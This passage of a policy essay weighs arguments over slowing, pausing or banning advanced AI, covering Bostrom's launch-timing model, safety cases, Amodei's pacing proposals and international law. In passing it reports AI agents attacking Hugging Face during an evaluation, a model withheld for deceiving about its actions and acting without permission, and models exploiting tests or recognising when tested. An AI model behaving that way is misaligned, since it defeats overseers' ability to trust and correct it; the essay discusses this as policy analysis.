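| 60 years | 3% | 15% |

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. Someone who also cares whether humanity continues would accept much less risk. Consent is also a problem for the surgery analogy, because a patient chooses an operation, while most people would have no say in launching a superintelligent system. And if nobody knows what such a system would do, nobody knows whether it would reverse ageing. The 1,400-year figure is at least as speculative as the extinction estimates it is supposed to outweigh.

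Bostrom also considers delaying launch while researchers make AI safer. In his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast research favours an earlier launch because the risk soon becomes small, and so does very slow research because waiting achieves little. If the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

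So even a model that gives enormous weight to the benefits of superintelligence can support a delay. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They deny that the only choice is between getting the benefits now and never getting them, and want people to take the time to do the job properly.

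### Concentrated power and careless rivals

Rules about dangerous AI could leave a few rich companies in control of the technology, for example if developers need a licence that only those companies can afford. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised this objection when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on 30 November 2026 for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam fears that such rules would let established companies keep out competitors. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

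Amodei's proposal could benefit Anthropic's shareholders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but a self-interested proposal can still be good.

Bengio expects power to become concentrated even without regulation, because few organisations will be able to afford the rising cost of training the most advanced systems. He would require those organisations to give independent scientists and civil society a role in their governance, and to let trusted researchers examine their code under controlled conditions. In 2024 he conceded that open models, which anyone can download and modify, might be doing more good than harm for safety because academics can study them, but he expected this to change as models became more powerful.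 Concentration is therefore a credible danger of regulation, but how much regulation adds to it depends on details such as whether it exempts smaller developers.

A developer that slows down may also lose its lead to a less careful one. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company stopped for a year while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the Chinese developers could well take the lead.

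Bengio takes this danger seriously because he fears that autocrats could use AGI to stay in power and extend their dominance. But he argues that the harm from an out-of-control superintelligent system would cross borders, so everyone would lose, no matter which country had built it. This gives rival governments a reason to slow down together, though it doesn't help a government that slows down alone.

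Holding back a finished system also creates a security risk. In an interview covered in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Christiano said that if a company built a very powerful AI system and then delayed its release for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. His concern conflicts with Bostrom's advice, which in many cases is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That pause would let safety researchers study the actual system, but it would come when the system was most worth stealing. According to Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano would rather slow down now, until companies have the security and governance to stop later.

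### Catastrophes that AI might prevent

Superintelligence might also help people avoid other disasters, such as wars and engineered pandemics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. Transition risk comes from the attempt to leave that situation, in this case by launching a superintelligent system. Waiting exposes people to more state risk but gives them time to reduce the transition risk.

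To survive, people have to avoid other catastrophes until the launch and then survive the launch itself:

Chance of survival = chance of no other catastrophe before the launch × chance that the launch goes well

Suppose launching an advanced AI today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, to 9%, then 8.1%. Suppose also that a successful launch would end all other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. If those dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the best time to launch is in about 22 years. If they have a 1% chance, the best time is in a little over a year. People who agree about AI can therefore disagree by two decades about how long to wait because they estimate the other dangers differently.

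The example favours an early launch in one respect, because it treats the other dangers as independent of AI, and they may not be. Bengio worries that AI could help to create biological weapons. If so, slower development might also reduce the danger of a pandemic. Nobody has good figures for either effect. The harm from delay is credible enough to count against waiting many decades, but a delay of a few months would expose people to very little of it.

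### Could a pause become permanent?

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this account, two forces drive AI progress. One is the steady improvement of computer chips, and the other is rapidly growing investment, which depends on the mood of the markets. A pause would end the investment boom, and investors might not come back for a long time. wolajacy therefore expects that a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest dry up, and that people might never have such a good opportunity again.

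Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, had argued the opposite three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks it unlikely that people would go an extremely long time without restarting AI development. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if the technology is as good as its supporters believe, future people will want it too.

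Both have some historical support. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990 but revived both times, which suggests that an AI winter need not be permanent. But a useful technology can also stall for a generation. American utilities ordered almost no nuclear reactors for about thirty years after the late 1970s, although the technology worked. High costs were part of the reason, so the case doesn't show what a pause alone would do.

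Whether wolajacy is right depends partly on how likely a pause is to become permanent and how bad that would be. Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction and that a pause would cut this to 5%. If never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, the pause would be a mistake if it had more than about a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If it were half as bad, the threshold would be about 11%. Most people would probably consider a world without superintelligence far better than one without humans, which would raise the threshold further. Even a long AI winter would be much less bad than a permanent stop, because people could still build superintelligence afterward.

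### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk. They promised to defend this claim in a later essay. They also argue on democratic grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes people an especially good explanation when a restriction burdens some of them much more than others. For example, restricting open models would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from them.

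They favour policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. They also want governments to get better at responding to new evidence.

They developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. On that view, governments should aim for resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

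Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They fear that nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If thousands of products depended on two or three approved models, a flaw in one model could affect a large share of the products at once. Fewer people would also have the tools and experience to build defences, which would be a serious weakness if an attacker obtained a powerful model anyway.

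Restrictions could plausibly cause harm in this way, but while a country can recover from a cyberattack and fix the weakness, resilience can't help anyone recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures that would increase society's resilience if AI is a normal technology, including support for open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Aryeh Englander, who researches AI risk, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay by asking how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. He didn't claim that this uncertainty made restrictions right. He liked their idea of choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought policies should also help if the risk is high.

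Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their claim rests on a known mechanism, the fragility of systems with few suppliers, and doesn't need a forecast. But Bengio can say the same about the mechanisms he describes. To conclude that restrictions would raise the overall risk, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to weigh the danger of fragility against the danger of losing control, and they insist that nobody can estimate the second. Englander's objection is weaker against their preference for robust policies than against their prediction. Incident reporting still looks good under his added condition. Free release of the most powerful models doesn't, because it could be disastrous if the risk is high, and neither does a permanent ban, because it would be a great loss if the risk is negligible.

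### Which mistake can people undo?

The scientists' main reply is that wrongly going ahead with AI would be worse than wrongly delaying it. If people delay AI and later learn that it was safe, they can still go ahead, and the cure for cancer in Bengio's example arrives "a bit later". If they go ahead and it wasn't safe, nobody may be left to correct the mistake. Druzin and colleagues also rely on irreversibility in their legal case for regulation. Grace goes furthest, calling the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation.

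The asymmetry holds more clearly for humanity as a whole than for individuals. Ending a delay doesn't bring back the people who died during it. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, and if Bostrom is right about the benefits, superintelligence might have saved many of them. The reply also assumes that people could resume development where they left off.

Anthropic's recent decision to postpone the main training of its next model is close to the best case for the reply. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve security and alignment. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and compliance and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If Anthropic finds in January that the caution was unnecessary, it can start training with most of its lead intact.

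Such a delay is easy to justify, even on assumptions that exaggerate its harm. Suppose that it postponed superintelligence by the full six weeks, and that superintelligence would have saved everyone who died in that time, about seven million people. If all lives count equally, reducing the chance of eight billion deaths by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.91%, would make the delay worthwhile. The delay probably does less harm and less good than this, because other companies are still training models and Anthropic has continued its smaller experiments.

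Achieving even that much depends on how people use the delay. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists three things people need: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. A company that paused for six weeks and then resumed with the same methods would have lost that time for almost no benefit.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of a permanent ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. Governments can repeal a prohibition, but if a ban is meant to be permanent, its supporters can't defend it by saying that people will get the benefits later. They have to argue that the danger outweighs everything people would give up. That is fairly easy for someone who puts the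 risk at 90%, but someone who says only that nobody knows the risk also needs the moral premise that no benefit could justify the gamble.

A developer that delays while its rivals continue may never recover its lead. Suppose a careful developer would create a 10% risk of catastrophe by launching now and an 8% risk by launching after a delay, while a careless rival would create a 20% risk. The delay increases the overall risk if it gives the rival more than about a one-in-six chance of launching first. The rival's launch couldn't be undone either, so in that case the irreversibility of extinction counts against the delay.

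In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) tries to avoid this by making the pause conditional. One company stops training more capable models, moves its researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its competitors don't follow. That makes the mistake easier to correct, but the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others will follow, and Irving admits that companies tend not to act on such evidence. If the company's lead is rarely more than a few months, as Amodei says, it also has to decide quickly.

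## Which policies does the argument support?

Bengio's premises give governments a reason to do something about AI, but the proposed measures range from research grants to a worldwide ban. The more burdensome a measure is, the more its supporters have to show beyond the premises. They need reasons to think that it would reduce the danger, that developers would comply, and that people could tolerate the burden, none of which follows from the fact that experts disagree.

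| Policy, from cheapest to most expensive | What must be true besides the argument's premises |
|---|---|
| Safety research and monitoring | The work has some chance of helping |
| Disclosure and outside evaluation | Somebody will act on what the evaluators find |
| A duty to show safety before training or release | There is a standard of evidence that a safe system could meet, and somebody independent can judge it |
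| A conditional slowdown | Extra time would make AI safer, enough rivals would slow down too, and the delay in benefits is bearable |
| A ban on superintelligence until stated conditions are met | Governments can enforce the ban for as long as it lasts, people can bear the loss of benefits for that long, and the conditions are ones that somebody could meet |

### Research, monitoring and disclosure

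If nobody has a method for controlling superintelligence, that is a direct reason to pay people to look for one. Someone who puts the risk at the superforecasters' 0.38% can support this as easily as someone who shares Irving's 50%, because the research costs little compared with the harm a catastrophe would do. A particular project may still be a bad idea, for example if it mainly helps a company build stronger systems, but that objection doesn't apply to all research on control.

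Monitoring is nearly as easy to justify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face attack the company stopped relying only on sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where it trains and tests models. It now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI could take this step without first deciding whether AI might wipe out humanity.

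But if a company only monitors itself, everyone else has to trust its account of the results. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders from groups such as METR who would have the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI soon followed.

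Sceptics have a reason to support disclosure too, because they should expect the evaluators to find evidence that the worried scientists are wrong. Disclosure also makes more demanding policies possible, such as a slowdown, since no company can safely agree to slow down if it can't check whether its competitors have done so. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any such agreement.

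The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, which companies will resist. Anthropic let METR's researchers in but removed the most important evidence from their report. Evaluation also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that US congressman Ted Lieu welcomed Amodei's evaluators but told him they would have limited effect "if you can't control your models". Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic can turn its systems off, now and in the future.

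### A duty to show that a system is safe

A government could turn Bengio's demand for strong evidence of safety into a rule by requiring a safety case for each of the most powerful AI systems, which would shift the burden of proof to developers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases come from industries in which accidents are especially serious. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the method to AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A company whose explanation wasn't good enough would have to wait before developing or deploying the system.

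On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published a post called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it deals only with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. The recommendations come under three headings:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which they block it.
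- **Containment.** Developers should use models from the current training run to attack the sandboxes and find the gaps before another model does.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect dangerous actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that raises its score, and people who read it would learn less about what the model was doing.

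These are sensible precautions, but they don't amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November the company had reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It accepts that this slows its releases.

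OpenAI had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in internal tests. According to the Wall Street Journal account quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A requirement to show safety can therefore stop a release, at least when tests reveal problems. A model that passes its tests is harder to judge, because it may have recognised that it was being tested.

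The rule has to apply before training as well as before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a duty that began at release would have come too late. But before training there is no finished model to test, so the safety case has to rely on containment and on what developers know about earlier models. OpenAI relies most heavily on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage, because that is when it is least sure of a model's alignment.

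Someone also has to judge the evidence, and at OpenAI the company's own staff do, although its internal Safety Advisory Group may review their decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company therefore writes the case, decides whether it is good enough and earns the money if it approves. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body would be more independent of any single company but not of the industry.

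In his second essay, Amodei goes further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to carry out compulsory tests. A model's training or use could be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards hadn't improved to match. He would also leave companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules, though liability alone would be a poor defence against extinction because no one would survive to bring a claim.

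The hardest part is choosing the standard. In September the US senator Chris Van Hollen wrote that if OpenAI could not guarantee the safety of GPT-6 Astra, the company should withdraw it from public use immediately. No developer could meet that standard for any powerful model, so in practice it would be a ban. If the standard is too low, a safety case becomes a formality. The argument from uncertainty gives governments a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't establish how much they should require.

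In a post on 30 November by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor a model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

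OpenAI would decide when a model reaches a threshold by combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

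### Slowing down on conditions

A safety case can delay one company's model, but proposals for a slowdown are meant to slow the whole industry. Amodei connects his September essay to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei proposes three steps, starting with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

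Amodei thinks a slowdown would work now because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he believes the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed that year made little sense, because researchers couldn't have done much with the time.

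There was at least as much uncertainty in 2023 as there is now. Amodei opposed a pause then but supports a slowdown now because he has changed his mind about what researchers could do with the time and how fast the danger is growing. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Someone who accepts Irving's prediction that the most important questions will stay open has less reason to expect as much from an extra year as Amodei does.

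In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help develop its successors. If every generation of models helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait at most six, even if AI did the research almost instantly. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 generations a year and so is much weaker than the law Amodei wants.

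A waiting period is easier to check than most limits on progress because an evaluator only needs to know when training ended and when the company began using the model for research. But it limits how often models improve, not how much each one improves. A company could respond by making larger improvements in each generation, or by dividing its work so that no single model counts as new.

Enforcement is a bigger problem for the slowdown as a whole. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US and Chinese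 governments have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but that falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own estimate the American lead over China is rarely more than a year. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Unless Chinese developers slow down too, American companies would use up their lead before gaining the time he wants. He proposes widening the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres. That might work, but it would also make China less inclined to cooperate, which could undermine his plan for coordination.

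An invented example shows how much depends on whether rivals comply. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if everyone carries on as now. If every major developer slowed down, it would fall to 4%. If only the careful ones did, the careless ones would take the lead and it would rise to 14%. With a probability p that everyone slows down, an attempted slowdown reduces the risk if:

4p + 14(1 − p) < 10

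This is true when p is above 40%. The threshold would still be 40% if all three risks were ten times lower. Two people who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is can therefore need the same confidence in enforcement to expect a slowdown to reduce the risk, and a better estimate of p(doom) wouldn't help them decide whether it would. Irving's conditional pause, which a company would abandon if its rivals didn't follow, is meant to limit the loss if p turns out to be low.

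Many critics would accept these difficulties and still want more than Amodei does. The US congressman Ro Khanna called for a pause on self-improving AI, with criminal and civil liability for companies whose systems break the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even Anthropic's safety practices, which Amodei hopes its rivals will copy, "still woefully inadequate". If thezvi is right, a policy that brought every company up to Anthropic's level would still leave a large danger.

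### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio both signed. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

Under this wording, the ban stays in place as long as experts are divided, so its supporters don't have to estimate the probability of extinction or show that it passes some threshold. A government can't measure the risk, but it can find out whether researchers agree, so requiring agreement avoids many of the problems that deep uncertainty causes for other rules.

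The proposal to keep a ban in place until there is broad consensus on safety does not specify how much agreement is enough. Suppose broad consensus means that nine in ten AI researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or less. Only about a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did. That question covered AI in general, and researchers might be more confident about a particular design they had examined. Even so, opinion would have to change a great deal to reach nine in ten. A strict definition would also let a small minority keep the ban in place, and whoever chose which scientists to count would strongly influence the result.

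If Irving is right that people can't settle the most important questions in time, the condition for lifting the ban may never be met. A ban meant to be temporary would then be permanent in practice, and as hard to defend as one intended to be permanent. Supporters of the statement should therefore either hope that Irving is wrong about research or believe that humanity can do without superintelligence indefinitely.

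The condition about public support rests on a democratic premise, that nobody should take such a risk on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it, and not on whether the technology is safe. A person could hold this view even if they thought the risk was small. The condition also answers an objection to Bostrom's comparison with surgery, since the patients would get a say in the operation.

A ban also needs stronger enforcement than a slowdown, because a single violation could cause the harm. At first, inspectors could look for the huge data centres that the most advanced models need. Inspection would become harder as researchers found more efficient methods. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous system fell by two-thirds every year, after five years it would be less than half a percent of the original amount. Governments would then have to inspect far smaller facilities, so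 a ban that worked well at first could fail by its tenth year.

Some politicians want the ban without the conditions. Common Dreams describes a bill from Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to justify this or any other permanent ban.

OpenAI now uses language close to the statement's. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports an earlier post in which the company wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI also refers to democratic choices, but it has not specified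 how anyone would enforce its limits or what role governments would have, so for now OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions are met.

### The same argument in international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to act, whichever of these policies they prefer. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many experts think AI might threaten humanity's existence. There is no scientific consensus on the probability, but people generally agree that it isn't zero.
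2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty doesn't excuse states from acting.
3. The principle no longer applies only to the environment, and covers any existential risk to humanity.
4. Under human rights law, states must actively protect the right to life, so they have to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

In this version, unsettled science triggers the duty. If a government replied that the experts disagree, it would be confirming the first step. Druzin and colleagues stress that most of the worried experts claim only that the probability is unclear and that nobody can dismiss it, not that it is high.

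The weakest step is the move from environmental law to AI. States have written the precautionary principle into many environmental treaties, but no treaty applies it to the risk of extinction from AI. International courts have been careful with the principle even in environmental cases. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A year earlier, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach might help to interpret their treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope.

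A government could also dispute the last step. The United Nations committee that interprets the right to life refers to reasonably foreseeable threats. Extinction from AI is foreseeable in the sense that many scientists have warned of it, but a government's lawyers could reply that nobody can foresee something whose probability and causes are both in dispute. That reply becomes easier to make as the case relies more heavily on uncertainty.

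If a court accepted the whole argument, it would probably require only the cheaper policies. The most widely accepted version of the precautionary principle, from the Rio Declaration, refers to cost-effective measures. Those would include research, disclosure and perhaps safety cases, but a state could plausibly deny that a ban is cost-effective. Some states could say they have begun to comply, since the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess.

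Enforcement is difficult here too. The United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, don't accept the International Court of Justice's general power to decide cases against them. The United Nations could still ask the court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. The opinion wouldn't be binding, but it would make it harder for a government to claim that uncertainty excuses inaction.

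### The same doubts, different choices

Gowers is unsure how worried to be about extinction, but he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem. He chose the least demanding policy in the table when he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute, though Tsimerman himself expects more from a treaty.

Gowers also declined to sign a letter that 25 Fields medallists published on 11 September 2026. The letter is about AI's effect on mathematics, so his refusal doesn't show that he is less concerned than his colleagues about catastrophic risk. Its title, given in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), seems to refer to AI systems with the wrong goals, but the letter doesn't address that problem. It appeared three days after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.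 Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that the medallists object to companies using mathematical problems to measure their models, and believe that large numbers of proofs nobody understands would damage the subject.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He declined to sign mainly because the medallists treat solving problems as only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians, including him, are drawn more to the problems, and he didn't want to suggest that their temperament is wrong. His refusal isn't evidence of which policies he would support against catastrophic risk.

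Another letter that month did concern that risk. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the president of Britain's national academy of sciences to say that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. Terence Tao, who signed the medallists' letter, supported this one too but wasn't eligible to sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

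Bengio and Hinton accept much the same uncertainty as Gowers and have signed the call for a ban. They also put their names to Chan and colleagues' call for disclosure, alongside Pachocki and Clark, whose companies are trying to build more powerful AI. People who disagree about a ban can agree on disclosure because they don't have to agree about rivals, enforcement or the value of superintelligence.

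Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. None of these depends on a low estimate of the risk. Khanna demanded that Amodei state his p(doom), but the number would explain little about his policy. Amodei denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends on how people build it.

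Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The Statement on Superintelligence would require developers to stop building superintelligence until scientists agreed that somebody could build it safely. So while experts remain divided, Amodei's rule allows Anthropic to continue, whereas the statement would prohibit anyone from building superintelligence.

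## What evidence could answer the argument?

An obvious complaint about the argument from uncertainty is that nothing could answer it. Nobody can completely rule out a catastrophe, so someone determined to worry can keep worrying whatever the tests show.

### Certainty and assurance

The complaint is fair against anyone who demands certainty. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in his co-written article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), considers it unacceptable to have "only probabilistic confidence" in the control of superintelligent AI. But he also thinks people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs, so even a proof of safety wouldn't satisfy him.

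Yampolskiy believes self-improving AI is impossible to control, and anyone who accepts his reasoning has little use for further evidence. He thinks people would have to explain, predict and verify the system's choices, and he doubts they could do so without being as intelligent as the system. He overlooks that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a simple program can check every step of a proof that its programmer could never have discovered.

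Evidence can satisfy someone who states how much risk they would accept. Suppose someone puts the risk from a particular system at 10% and would accept 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disaster have to fall from 1:9 to 1:999, so this person needs evidence about 111 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. Three independent findings, each five times as likely if the system is safe, would be enough. To reach Price's one in 10 million, the evidence would have to be about 1.1 million times as likely, and to reach certainty, the factor would have to be infinite.

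Passing a test isn't evidence that a system is safe if a dangerous system would pass just as reliably. Researchers therefore need evidence of safety that a dangerous system couldn't easily fake, perhaps from its internal calculations or from experiments on how training shapes goals. They may not find any, but that would reflect the difficulty of assessing AI systems rather than a flaw in the argument.

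Bengio's wording could mean that he demands certainty or something less, but his research suggests the latter. The guardrail he designed with Cohen and colleagues lets its operators choose how small a chance of failure they will accept, which would be pointless if only certainty were good enough. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence ask for broad scientific consensus, which does not require certainty either.

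Most of the concerned scientists seem to want assurance, but they rarely specify how much. This is a weakness, because developers can't aim for an unstated target and critics will suspect that it would change. Regulators don't have a target to offer either. A statement about the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried by the news agency AAP, called risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

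Sceptics who believe that people will fix AI's problems as they appear should also name a failure that would change their minds. If they treat every incident that people survive as proof that they are right, no evidence could count against their view until it was too late.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year with advice from more than 100 independent experts, centers on what Bengio and his co-authors call the evidence dilemma. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

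Waiting is safe only if:

Time between convincing evidence and serious harm > time needed to respond

If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and negotiations wait for evidence that arrives one year before the harm, the treaty will come too late, however good the evidence is. Bengio told AFP in the interview carried by The Straits Times, "Society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place."

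Getting convincing evidence hasn't become easier. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that tests before release don't always predict how a system behaves in use, and that developers often withhold important information. The time available may also be shrinking. In November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that AI will outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports this forecast but cautions that the group's models may well be wrong, and that nobody has evidence yet of AI improving itself in a self-sustaining cycle.

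Governments can respond faster if they decide in advance what to do. Under an if-then commitment, a developer agrees to apply specified safeguards or stop if tests find a particular dangerous ability. People can argue about the threshold beforehand, when less money depends on the answer, but they still have to trust the tests.

Governments can also act to get better evidence. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from around the world ask policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers. This avoids most of the dilemma because, if the danger turns out to be small, the developers will have lost some time and perhaps some trade secrets, but nobody will have given up a useful technology.

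Research may not produce answers fast enough. Irving expects the main disputes to remain open when people have to make the important decisions. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as saying that the science needed to show that advanced systems are reliable is "not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He thinks people may still be able to limit the damage. Since he blames economic pressure, slower development might give researchers a better chance of finding answers in time, at least on questions they can answer without building a superintelligent system.

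### Would there be chances to intervene?

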